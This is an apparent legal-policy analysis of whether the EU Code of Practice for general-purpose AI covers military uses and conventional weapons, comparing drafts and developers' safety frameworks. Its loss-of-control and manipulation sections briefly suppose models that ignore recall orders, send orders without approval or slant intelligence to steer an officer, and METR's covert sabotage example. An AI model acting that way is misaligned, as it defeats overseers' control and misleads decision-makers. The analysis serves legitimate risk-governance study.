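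Of the four named risks, cyber offence comes closest to the everyday work of armed forces. An attack that shuts down a country's power grid is a large-scale cyberattack whether criminals or a military cyber command carries it out. The definition does not cover jamming an enemy's radios or repairing the army's own networks. Breaking into one general's phone may be sophisticated but not large in scale, though a model that could do it would probably also do well in tests of larger attacks.

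### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the risk that a model helps someone strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises multi-turn exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Armed forces run psychological operations, and sending soldiers' families masses of personalised messages saying the war is lost would target a large population. Samwald and colleagues do not define high-stakes decision-makers, but a general who decides whether to fire on approaching aircraft should qualify. The definition would cover a hostile state using a model to impersonate a minister and persuade that general to stand down.

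Read literally, the definition also covers military deception that is lawful under international law, such as a false landing plan meant to mislead an invading army's commander, because it has no exception for ruses of war. A developer could reply that such a plan is not "harmful", the word in the risk's name. The chapter partly supports this reply, because signatories should interpret doubtful cases in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, and misleading an invader would rarely harm the Union.

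The definition concerns human behaviour and beliefs, so it excludes decoys that fool only a drone's camera. It also excludes honest mistakes, because they are not strategic. For example, it would not cover a planning assistant that misreads a report and overstates the enemy's losses, even if the error badly misleads a commander.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

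The loss-of-control risk depends on how the model behaves. If a model that steers armed drones does not bring them back when ordered to, its operators have lost control of it. The same would be true of a model that kept sorting invoices after being told to stop, though the drones make the consequences far worse. If a model bombs a bridge because an officer ordered it to, the model is under control and the definition does not cover the damage. The definition also excludes an ordinary missile that nobody can recall after launch, because it covers only loss of control over models.

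Radio jamming is harder to classify. If an enemy cuts the link to the drones, their operators can no longer direct the model, which fits the literal definition. But all the causes that Samwald and colleagues list concern the model itself, so jamming alone probably does not count. The model's behavior after losing contact does belong in the assessment, since a developer can test whether it returns to base or keeps looking for targets.

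### Whether an army is a "malicious actor"

The definitions of CBRN and cyber offence both mention "malicious actors", which the chapter does not define. A developer might argue that the phrase means terrorists and criminals, and that it can therefore ignore any help its model gives to a state's armed forces.

The text gives little support to this argument. The main sentence of each definition does not mention actors. The phrase appears only in the sentences that begin "This includes", which under the chapter's glossary introduce a non-exhaustive minimum. Even there, the part about increasing impact is not clearly tied to malicious actors, and it fits states well. An experienced weapons programme has already overcome the barriers to entry, so a model would mainly help it do more damage.

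The glossary also defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", without excluding governments. When Samwald and colleagues meant only private groups, they said so, as in their rules on protecting model weights against theft, which mention "non-state external threats".

The drafting history gives the developer a slightly better argument. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed "State" first among the actors that could drive a systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dropped that list, and its CBRN definition referred to malicious actors. A developer could read this as a decision to leave states out, but the drafters replaced most of the classification that contained the list, including the categories for intent and novelty, so the change is weak evidence of a decision about states in particular.

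Help to a hostile army therefore counts. So does help to any state seeking chemical or biological weapons, since international treaties ban both. The difficult cases involve friendly forces acting lawfully. Suppose a member state's cyber command uses a model to prepare an attack on an enemy's railways. Few people would call it malicious, but the malware could spread to European railways that use the same equipment. The developer should assess that risk under the main sentence of the definition, whether or not it considers the customer malicious.

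France's nuclear forces are an even harder case. The main sentence covers enabling nuclear attacks and makes no exception for a state's deterrent, but the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the Member States. In practice, the developer has to test what information its model can provide about nuclear weapons anyway, because other people can use the model too. This testing doesn't require the developer to judge French defence policy.

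The meaning of "malicious" matters more when the developer chooses safeguards. If the cyber command is itself a source of risk, the developer has to justify giving the command access. Otherwise, the developer can cite its checks on the customer as a safeguard, because the chapter lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation.

### A model connected to military planning software

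A defence contract can change how a developer has to test for the four named risks, though it does not add a fifth. Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum requirements for model elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the scenario they are studying. They must also match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving the model equivalent tools.

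The requirement to match misuse actors' capabilities is much harder to meet when the scenario involves a hostile army. A criminal might only try clever prompts, while an army could fine-tune a stolen copy of the model on its own data and build software around it.

The expected context depends on the integrations the developer plans or is considering for its model. Suppose a developer agrees with a contractor to connect its model to a defence ministry's planning software. The software gives the model maps, weather data, intelligence reports and a database of the enemy's computer networks, and lets it draft orders for an officer to approve. Testing the model in an ordinary chat window is then no longer enough.

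| Named risk | Question for a test in a chat window | Question for a test with planning tools |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Does the model give dangerous advice about toxic chemicals? | Can it combine maps and weather data to make a chemical attack worse? |
| Cyber offence | Can it write code that exploits a known weakness? | Can it choose targets from a network database and attack many of them at once? |
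| Harmful manipulation | Can it write persuasive false messages? | Does it slant intelligence summaries to steer the officer's decision? |
| Loss of control | Does it resist instructions to stop? | Does it send orders without approval, or carry on after the officer cancels a plan? |

Testers can do all of this without the ministry's secrets, using invented maps and a simulated network, because the chapter requires only equivalent tools. Its examples of testing methods also include proxy evaluations for classified materials, in which harmless tasks stand in for secret ones. None of the questions in the table tests how well the model plans an artillery barrage. That ability could matter to the planning software's buyers and victims, but it falls under none of the four named risks.

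A developer without a defence contract may have to run similar tests, because Appendix 3.2 also covers integrations that others already use for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. For example, if a newspaper reports that a ministry has connected a rival's model to planning software, a developer that sells a comparable model through an API without restricting military customers would have trouble excluding the same use. If the rival's integration is secret, the developer does not know of it and need not match it.

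The November 2024 draft would have required developers to test each model both in a likely system and in one that showed its "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". The drafters asked how this could work for open-source models and for models sold to other businesses, where the developer often does not see the final product. The final text does not separately require developers to build such a system, but testers must still use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model.

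The connection to planning software may come long after the model's release. Measure 7.6 lists a material change in a model's integrations as one possible reason to update the Model Report, the document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if the change materially undermines that explanation. If the contractor makes the connection, the developer has a reasonable time to update the report after learning of the grounds for an update. If the developer itself changes the model, for instance by training it to operate the planning software, and the change triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

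The connection can also make the developer ineligible for an exemption. Signatories do not need independent external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. A model qualifies only if they know of no difference, including in its access to tools, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. A developer whose model has gained access to a database of enemy networks would find it hard to claim the exemption for cyber offence.

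### How the list changed between drafts

Before the final text, the experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025), a second on 19 December (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*), and a third in March 2025 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

| Text | Named risks |
|---|---|
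| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination no longer among the named risks |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |

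Automated AI research lost its separate place in December, when the drafters made it part of loss of human oversight. The definitions changed as well, in ways that matter for armed forces:

- Cyber offence became narrower. In November it covered offensive abilities such as finding vulnerabilities, and from December only those that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
- CBRN became broader. Both 2024 drafts spoke of enabling "weapons attacks", while the final text adds accidents and materials.
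- Greater impact is now enough for both CBRN and cyber offence. The December definitions did not mention it, and without it a developer could more easily have ignored help to a state that already had such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation now includes high-stakes decision-makers. The December definition was about campaigns on a large scale, so deceiving a single commander would hardly have counted.

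The main public dispute over the list was about fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the Code should focus on extreme risks or give other risks equal attention, and calls the outcome a compromise. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the named risks no longer included discrimination or privacy. In a joint letter on the same draft, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), civil society groups complained that fundamental rights now appeared only for information.

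Neither the two 2024 drafts nor the final text names conventional weapons or military use as a systemic risk. They come closest in a separate list of model capabilities that can be sources of risk. The November draft listed "weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" alongside CBRN. The December draft changed this to "other weapon acquisition" capabilities and the final text to "other such weapon acquisition" capabilities, which may tie the phrase more closely to CBRN.

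The December draft also listed additional risks that signatories would have had to consider, including harm from a model's control of physical systems and failures caused by wide reliance on a few models. Both would have applied to armed forces that ran their air defences on the same model. The final text lists control of physical systems among the possible sources of risk.

The drafters' criteria, published in December, may help explain why the named risks do not include conventional weapons. The drafters looked for risks that major international frameworks recognised, that a model provider could assess, and that developers or scientists had already shown how to assess, at least in part. These criteria favour subjects that AI developers were already studying.

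It is harder to find out whether anyone asked for conventional weapons to be added. The drafters received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office's survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked which risks the drafters should add first and allowed 500 characters for the answer. The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, so outsiders can learn what a respondent proposed only if the respondent published it.

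## How conventional weapons can enter through open-ended risk identification

Conventional weapons are not among the four risks named in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, so they can enter a signatory's assessment only through the open-ended search for other risks in Measure 2.1(1). In that search, a signatory should at least consider whether its model could help people build or use conventional weapons. It can then conclude that the risk is not systemic, but for some weapons and users it would need good evidence.

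### The three steps of Measure 2.1(1)

A signatory works through these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", starting from the types of risk in Appendix 1.1.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk on the list, using Appendix 1.2, and its sources, using Appendix 1.3.
3. On the basis of that analysis, it decides which of the risks are systemic.

The five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples that signatories must draw upon, such as major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure or economic security, and the concentration of power. None of the examples mentions weapons. But a bomb in a railway station endangers public security in any ordinary sense, and the word "could" sets a low bar for adding a risk to the list.

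When signatories compile the list, they must consider information that isn't specific to their own model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts. They must also consider what they know about their own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. For example, if police reported that a bomb-maker had relied on a rival's chatbot, a signatory with a comparable model should consider the report.

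The last kind of information comes from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. It counts even if they publish it without sending it to the signatory. A public warning from the AI Office about armed drones would therefore oblige every signatory to consider them, although each would still carry out the other two steps itself.

In the second step, Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the legal definition of systemic risk, and six contributing ones, which help with doubtful cases. For example, a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, materialises quickly, is hard to reverse or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm.

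### Where the texts mention weapons

The most direct reference to weapons on this route is in Appendix 1.3, where the list of model capabilities includes, after CBRN capabilities, "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". The drafters added "such" in 2025, and its meaning is open to argument.

On the narrowest reading, "such" refers back to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the entry covers only those. But then "other" adds very little, because the entry has already named CBRN capabilities. A defender of this reading could say that the phrase extends the entry beyond knowledge of how those weapons work to include help with obtaining and spreading them. On the widest reading, the entry covers every weapon, even a homemade pistol, and "such" is redundant.

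"Such" is better read as meaning weapons that can do harm comparable to CBRN weapons. A long-range missile or a large swarm of armed drones could qualify, but a rifle would not. This reading gives both words a function and fits the Code's rule for doubtful cases, which is based on the probability and severity of harm.

The dispute over "such" matters less than it might seem. Appendix 1.3 says that its list of potential sources of risk is not exhaustive, and a source is different from a risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained that a model can have a listed capability without posing a systemic risk. A risk can also be systemic when its source is not listed. A signatory that won the dispute would still have to analyse any conventional-weapons risk on its own list of risks.

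Other entries in Appendix 1.3 fit some weapons better. "Capabilities to control physical systems" describes a model that steers drones, and that entry is not limited by the word "such". The appendix also lists the ability to operate autonomously, a lack of reliable performance, the level of human oversight, and the balance between offence and defence, including the number and capabilities of malicious actors.

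The phrase "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" in Recital 110 of the AI Act gives little direct support for including conventional weapons, because it appears in a clause on CBRN risks and illustrates how a model might lower the barriers to them. Other parts of the recital give stronger support. It states that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" its examples, which cover serious consequences for public safety and negative effects on public security. It also mentions, separately from CBRN, a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure.

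### The three essential characteristics

Under Article 3(65), a signatory can treat a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.

For conventional weapons, the hardest condition to meet is usually that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* sets out three ways to read this condition. If it concerns broad categories of risk, it excludes a great deal, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it only requires a capability that advanced models have, such as producing text, it excludes very little. The paper settles on a middle reading, under which the level of risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm taken together, must be significantly higher with the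 most advanced models than with less advanced ones.

Suppose a provider estimates that a certain kind of drone attack would cause €500 million of damage. It puts the yearly probability of an attack at 2% if only older models are available and 3% if its new model is available too. The expected damage then rises from €10 million to €15 million a year. The Act does not specify whether a rise of that size is significant. The estimate would also be very uncertain, because there is little data on kinds of attack that have not happened yet.

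The comparison is between more and less advanced models, so a provider cannot dismiss a risk because its rivals' newest models give the same help, but it can point to an older model that anyone can download. The paper criticises the Act for this focus because a model can lose its status when better ones appear, even though its risks have not changed. Help with weapons could stop meeting the definition in the same way.

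The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter also took a strict view. In a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, they called specificity the core of the definition and asked the Commission to make clear that it interprets the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". The statement does not bind the AI Office, but a signatory would cite it.

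*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* contrasts a purely economic reading of "the Union market" with a broader one that includes the legal order on which the market rests, and prefers the broader one. An attack inside the Union could meet the condition on either reading. A war on another continent would usually meet it on neither, unless it interrupted European trade. The December 2024 draft listed "significant impact" among its considerations without mentioning the market, but the final text mentions it, as the Act does.

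Under the Act, the risk must be able to spread, while Appendix 1.2 of the Code says the *impact* must. Taken literally, the Code's wording would exclude nearly every weapon, because the effects of an explosion do not spread from one software company to the next. It would also exclude nerve gas, although the Code treats CBRN attacks as systemic risks. The sensible reading is that the model's dangerous help must be able to reach many people through the products that companies build on it.

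### Three examples

The three conditions give different results for different weapons and users. The table shows the likely results, assuming the provider's model is among the most advanced.

| Example | Specific to advanced capabilities? | Significant impact on the Union market? | Able to spread at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-state group gets help to build and guide armed drones | Yes, if the model helps clearly more than older ones | Yes, if a serious attack in Europe is foreseeable | Yes, if the model is widely available |
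| A state gets help to design a better missile | Doubtful for an experienced programme | Depends on the state and its targets | Doubtful |
| An army selects targets faster, with weak human review | Doubtful | Rarely, if the war is far away | Only if several armies rely on the model |

**Armed drones.** A small group can buy drones in a shop and find plenty of advice about them online. An advanced model could help most with work that would otherwise need an engineer, such as writing guidance software and finding out why a system fails. The provider can measure this help by giving the same harmless stand-in task to three comparable groups, one using its new model, one using an older model and one using no model. If the new model makes little difference, the risk does not meet the first condition.

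If the difference is large, the other two conditions are easier to meet. A handful of people could carry out an attack that closed a major airport for days and disrupted travel and trade across several countries. Appendix 1.2 treats this kind of asymmetric impact as a sign of systemic risk. One attack with limited damage might not be significant enough, but a provider has to consider all the groups that could use its model, and a model that anyone can subscribe to, or that is built into thousands of apps, can give many of them the same help. Of the three examples, this one is the most likely to qualify as a systemic risk.

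A government with an established missile programme already has engineers, test ranges and specialised simulation software. A general-purpose model might save those engineers time without enabling them to build a weapon they could not have built otherwise. The added risk could still be large where a state has money but few experts, and it will probably grow for every state as models get better at engineering.

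The impact on the Union depends on who has the missile. If a hostile state could use it to reach European cities, or to stop merchant ships on a route that European trade needs, the impact condition is probably met. If a Member State wants it for its own defence, the effect on the Union's public security is hard to call negative. The condition on spreading is hard to meet in either case, because one ministry is using the model for one programme. A provider could reply that a model that helps one state can help twenty, and that Appendix 1.3 mentions proliferation. Most providers could reasonably leave this risk out today, as long as they had checked what their model adds.

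Suppose an army uses a model to propose hundreds of targets a day from its intelligence feeds. Officers have less than a minute to check each one, and they approve some that turn out to be homes. Appendix 1.3 covers several of the causes, including unreliable performance and a low level of human oversight. But weak review is the army's decision, and an older model that made more mistakes might kill more civilians.

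*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* discusses a similar difficulty with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. More advanced models tend to make fewer of them, which suggests that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. But their remaining errors may be more convincing, so people may be more likely to act on them. The paper considers this, at best, a narrow way for hallucinations to qualify as a systemic risk. The same argument could apply to an officer who has stopped questioning a model because it is usually right, but a provider would need evidence that this happens.

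Even then, mistakes on a distant battlefield would rarely meet the market condition. The case is stronger if several European armies rely on the same model, as with the air defence software discussed earlier.

### The argument that providers must consider conventional weapons

A regulator who wanted to hold a signatory to this route would start with the wording of Measure 2.1, under which signatories "will identify" the systemic risks they find through the three steps. Earlier drafts were weaker. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", and the December draft would have committed them to considering certain additional risks. In the third draft, according to a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the corresponding list was headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration". The final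 text dropped that optional category.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, criticises much of the Code in its review, *GPAI Code of Practice*, but welcomes the end of the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks. ALLAI was concerned with fundamental rights, but the new wording applies equally to public security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that providers are expected to look beyond the four named risks.

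The Code's recitals support a broad search for risks. Under the precautionary principle in recital (g), a lack of good data is no reason to ignore a risk, and signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when identifying risks. A provider whose current model helps little with drone software should therefore consider how much the next version could help. Under recital (i), signatories should interpret the chapter according to its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider would defeat that purpose if it analysed a model's help with a radiological bomb but ignored its help with drones that might kill more people.

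The precautionary argument has limits. The December draft referred to Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lays down the precautionary principle for environmental policy, but the final recital does not. ALLAI thinks the Code applies the principle in a weakened form. A recital also cannot make a risk systemic if the risk lacks an essential characteristic.

One defence of the narrower third draft would not work well for weapons. As quoted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the drafters said at the time that other parts of the AI Act or other laws were better suited to some risks, and named data protection law and the Digital Services Act. Those laws have little to do with a model that helps someone build an armed drone. Criminal law can punish the builder but does not make the provider test its model.

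### The argument that providers may leave them out

A provider's lawyer would put most weight on the third step. Under Measure 2.1(1), the signatory must identify systemic risks on the basis of its own analysis, and the measure contains no test that an outsider could apply mechanically. ALLAI objects that the Code leaves risk identification, thresholds and the timing of assessments largely to providers, but the lawyer would treat this as the provider's margin of judgement.

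The lawyer could then argue that conventional weapons do not meet the conditions. A model may add little, because instructions for many of these weapons are already in books and on websites, and armies can buy expertise. Older models may add nearly as much as new ones. Most wars happen outside the Union. Recital 110 mentions weapons only in connection with CBRN, and the drafters did not make conventional weapons a named risk, even though for months they had a list of risk sources that included weapons.

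The principle of proportionality in recital (c) also helps the provider by tying the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk, so a provider need not study rifles as closely as viruses. Under recital (a), signatories can use less than state-of-the-art methods where these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A few days of testing by a missile engineer might be enough to show that a model adds nothing to a state programme.

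These are good reasons to reject a particular risk after examining it, but not to skip the examination. A provider cannot determine how much its model adds to information just from knowing that the information is available online, and a model on sale in Europe can help an attacker in Europe as well as a soldier elsewhere. A signatory that never put armed drones on its list would have trouble explaining why an attack with them could not be a risk to public security.

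A signatory that leaves conventional weapons out of its systemic risks might have to explain this to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks of the types in Appendix 1.1, and to justify its account of the systemic risks it found. Under Measure 10.1, the signatory must also keep track of its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. These records would show whether the signatory rejected conventional weapons for a reason or never considered them.

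A reasonable interpretation is therefore that signatories have to consider conventional weapons but do not always have to identify them as a systemic risk. If the provider of a leading model rejects the risk from a non-state group with drones, it should be able to support that decision with test results. For the other two examples, a shorter written explanation is usually enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* doubts that providers and the AI Office will use the open route much, even for discrimination or environmental harm, which the Code does mention. That doubt applies more strongly to conventional weapons, which have a weaker basis in the text.

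### What happens once a provider identifies the risk

If a signatory decides that help with armed drones is a systemic risk, it has to treat it much like the named risks, starting by developing scenarios under Measure 2.2. One might involve four people who buy commercial drones, use the model to write guidance software and attack an airport. Another might involve an experienced armed group that already has drones and wants them to withstand jamming.

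The signatory must then gather evidence about these scenarios by running state-of-the-art model evaluations, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected abilities. The Code's examples of methods include human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. The signatory must also model how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. These estimates can be qualitative, such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

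Evaluators need to know the subject they are testing. Under Appendix 3.4, a doctorate or three years of relevant work are signs of suitable expertise, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. An AI company may employ biologists and security researchers but no one who has worked on drones. Signatories must normally also use independent external evaluators. If they search early and find nobody qualified, they can go ahead without one but must account for the added uncertainty. Many people qualified to evaluate weapons capabilities may work for defence companies or governments, and some may not be free to take part.

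The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with the tiers or other criteria it has defined in advance. A model might reach a drone tier, for example, if people without engineering training can complete a stand-in guidance task much more often with the model than without it. The signatory must add a safety margin, for instance because its testers may have missed what a determined group could get out of the model. CSET points out that providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but that fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release. ALLAI rejects the idea that any systemic risk can be acceptable, and objects most to letting companies decide.

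If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it and assess it again, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. It could filter weapons material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask, or give full access only to vetted customers. These measures must withstand people who try to get around them.

Much of the relevant knowledge has civilian uses. Farmers use drones to inspect crops, and rescue services use them to find missing people, so a model that refused all questions about drone software would lose many legitimate users. Recital (f) encourages targeted methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful abilities, but notes that these take more technical effort. A provider that serves a defence ministry would also have to decide whether to give the ministry abilities it withholds from the public and, if so, justify the risks of the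 ministry's version too.

Identifying another risk creates work that continues after the release. The provider has to monitor the risk and, if it has defined risk tiers, estimate when its models will reach the next one. A signatory must also normally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. One exemption applies if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one with respect to each systemic risk that the signatory has identified. Every additional risk can therefore make the exemption harder to use, which gives providers a reason to keep their lists of identified risks short.

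The results go into the Model Report, which the signatory must give the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, or slightly later in some cases. The report includes the risk estimates, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories may redact passages only where national security laws that apply to them require it. This exception could matter a lot for weapons tests, especially if a government supplied the data or the testers. The public would see much less, because signatories publish summaries only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would help an attacker.

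## What developers assess today and whether the Code should name conventional weapons

A signatory that follows the Code's open-ended search has to justify its conclusions about conventional weapons, but it sends that justification to the AI Office, so outsiders mostly have to rely on two kinds of published document. In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. In a system card, or model card, it reports the test results for a particular model.

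In their published frameworks, developers consistently check whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, have hacking skills or show signs that they could escape human control. Conventional weapons appear mainly in usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do.

### OpenAI's published categories

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI treats any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm as systemic. This includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. A small group could do that much harm by bringing down an airliner with an armed drone. Yet OpenAI covers only the four risks that the Code names.

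OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments. It does not mention any risk that it considered and rejected, so readers cannot tell whether it examined explosives or armed drones. It may have given the AI Office that information. It could also have a legal reason for leaving them out, because a high death toll alone does not make a risk systemic under the AI Act.

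Two of OpenAI's definitions differ from the Code's in ways that matter for armed forces. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI gives influence operations and election interference as examples and does not mention high-stakes decision-makers, so deceiving a single general fits less well. For loss of control, it adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This definition could cover a model that steered an armed drone into a crowd against its operators' orders, but not one that hit the target its operators had chosen. OpenAI's loss-of-control tests therefore cannot replace an assessment of autonomous weapons.

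Even within CBRN, OpenAI concentrates on biology and chemistry. The middle of its three tiers describes a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI says it does less on nuclear weapons because much of the knowledge is secret and a builder would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, so nobody can fully study the risk "outside of a classified context". Ballistics is central to the design of conventional weapons, but OpenAI mentions it only as an obstacle to building a nuclear weapon.

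Before a release, OpenAI runs tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier. It also considers other evidence in its decision, such as the work of expert testers. The tiers cover only the four risks, so a model would not reach a higher tier by becoming very good at designing missiles.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses for its own risk decisions, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Help with armed drones could plausibly meet most of these criteria. Novelty is doubtful because militant groups were arming shop-bought drones before language models could write drone software.

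### The other developers

Other large developers chose similar categories. The frameworks that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published in early 2025 all covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft added advanced autonomy, and Amazon added automated AI research. xAI's 2025 framework covered malicious use, which it tested for in biology, chemistry and hacking, and loss of control. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI research. None of these documents had a separate category for conventional explosives, autonomous weapons or military decision support.

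The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates misuse by hostile people from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under misuse, it covers CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not conventional weapons. Google DeepMind expects the framework to "evolve substantially", so later versions may include them.

The omission reflects a wider weakness in how companies look for risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, rated twelve companies' frameworks. Most scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They covered only predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and had no process for detecting new threats. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe"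 with no way to measure them.

Some companies have rewritten their frameworks since that study. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists five versions of Anthropic's policy between February and July 2026. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and outside review of them. A general report lets a company discuss a danger that has no category of its own.

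In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which outside reviewers grade companies' safety practices, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with external testers, but OpenAI has no published tier for conventional weapons. The reviewers also flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging risk of harm.

Existing tests of military skill, such as *ARMOR 2025* and EdgeRunner AI's private tests, do not measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

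### Usage policies and capability assessments

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content on "weapons development, military and warfare", which the company lists among activities with a high risk of physical harm. The prohibition applies only to Mistral's own platform and applications, not to its open models or to models that customers or partners run on their own infrastructure. Taken literally, the policy bars an officer from planning a supply convoy with Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, but does not bar a ministry from doing so with a Mistral model on its own servers.

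Mistral intends this difference. In May 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). AFP put defence at 10% to 15% of the company's revenue.

Mistral has not published an assessment that could fill the gap either. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes Mistral among the companies that had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement of 2024, but had not yet published a safety framework. Mistral may still have an unpublished framework, because signatories do not always have to publish a summary.

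A usage policy sets rules for customers, but an assessment has to establish what the model can do for someone who ignores those rules, steals the weights or removes the refusals. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic added high-yield explosives to the weapons that its usage policy expressly forbids customers to develop. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks that rule, but the rule does not show whether Claude could help a chemist improve an explosive.

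Experts seem to share this view of usage bans. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safeguards, including a ban on high-stakes applications backed by checks on customers. The eight priority measures they drew from the answers included risk assessments before deployment but not the ban. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 86% of the experts agreed that such assessments would be effective. The survey did not ask about conventional weapons, and only 7.9% of the experts came from industry.

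A usage policy can still count against a company that left weapons out of its assessment. A signatory that bans weapons development because of the danger of physical harm has acknowledged that danger, and would have trouble explaining to the AI Office why the risk did not belong even on the initial list that Measure 2.1 requires.

### METR's example framework

METR has also written a sample framework for companies that want to follow the Code, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It takes the perspective of an imaginary developer, and METR cautions that it is only an illustration. In both the August and November 2025 versions, the developer always assesses the four named risks and selects others using criteria close to the Code's own.

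A company that copied the August version could easily miss conventional weapons. METR lists the model capabilities that its imaginary developer considers when selecting additional risks, from offensive cyber skills to tool use. The list omits the two entries in the Code that relate most directly to missiles and drones: "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" and the ability to control physical systems.

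The August version gives more guidance on justifying an omission. The imaginary developer commits to explaining in its model cards why it includes or excludes each risk. METR's own CBRN tier covers chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR leaves out radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few, and nuclear weapons because no model can overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material. The AI Office might not accept these reasons for a risk the Code names, since signatories must assess all of CBRN. For conventional weapons, though, a death toll would be a sensible way to sort cases. Most homemade bombs would kill fewer than 100 people, but an attack on an airliner or a crowded stadium might kill more.

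METR's example mentions armed forces in the part on sabotage. If a model became capable of secretly undermining important work, the developer would help users in high-stakes settings, such as the military, guard against this. This addresses a model that works against the army using it, but the example has no tier for a model that helps someone build or use a conventional weapon.

### The argument for a fifth named risk

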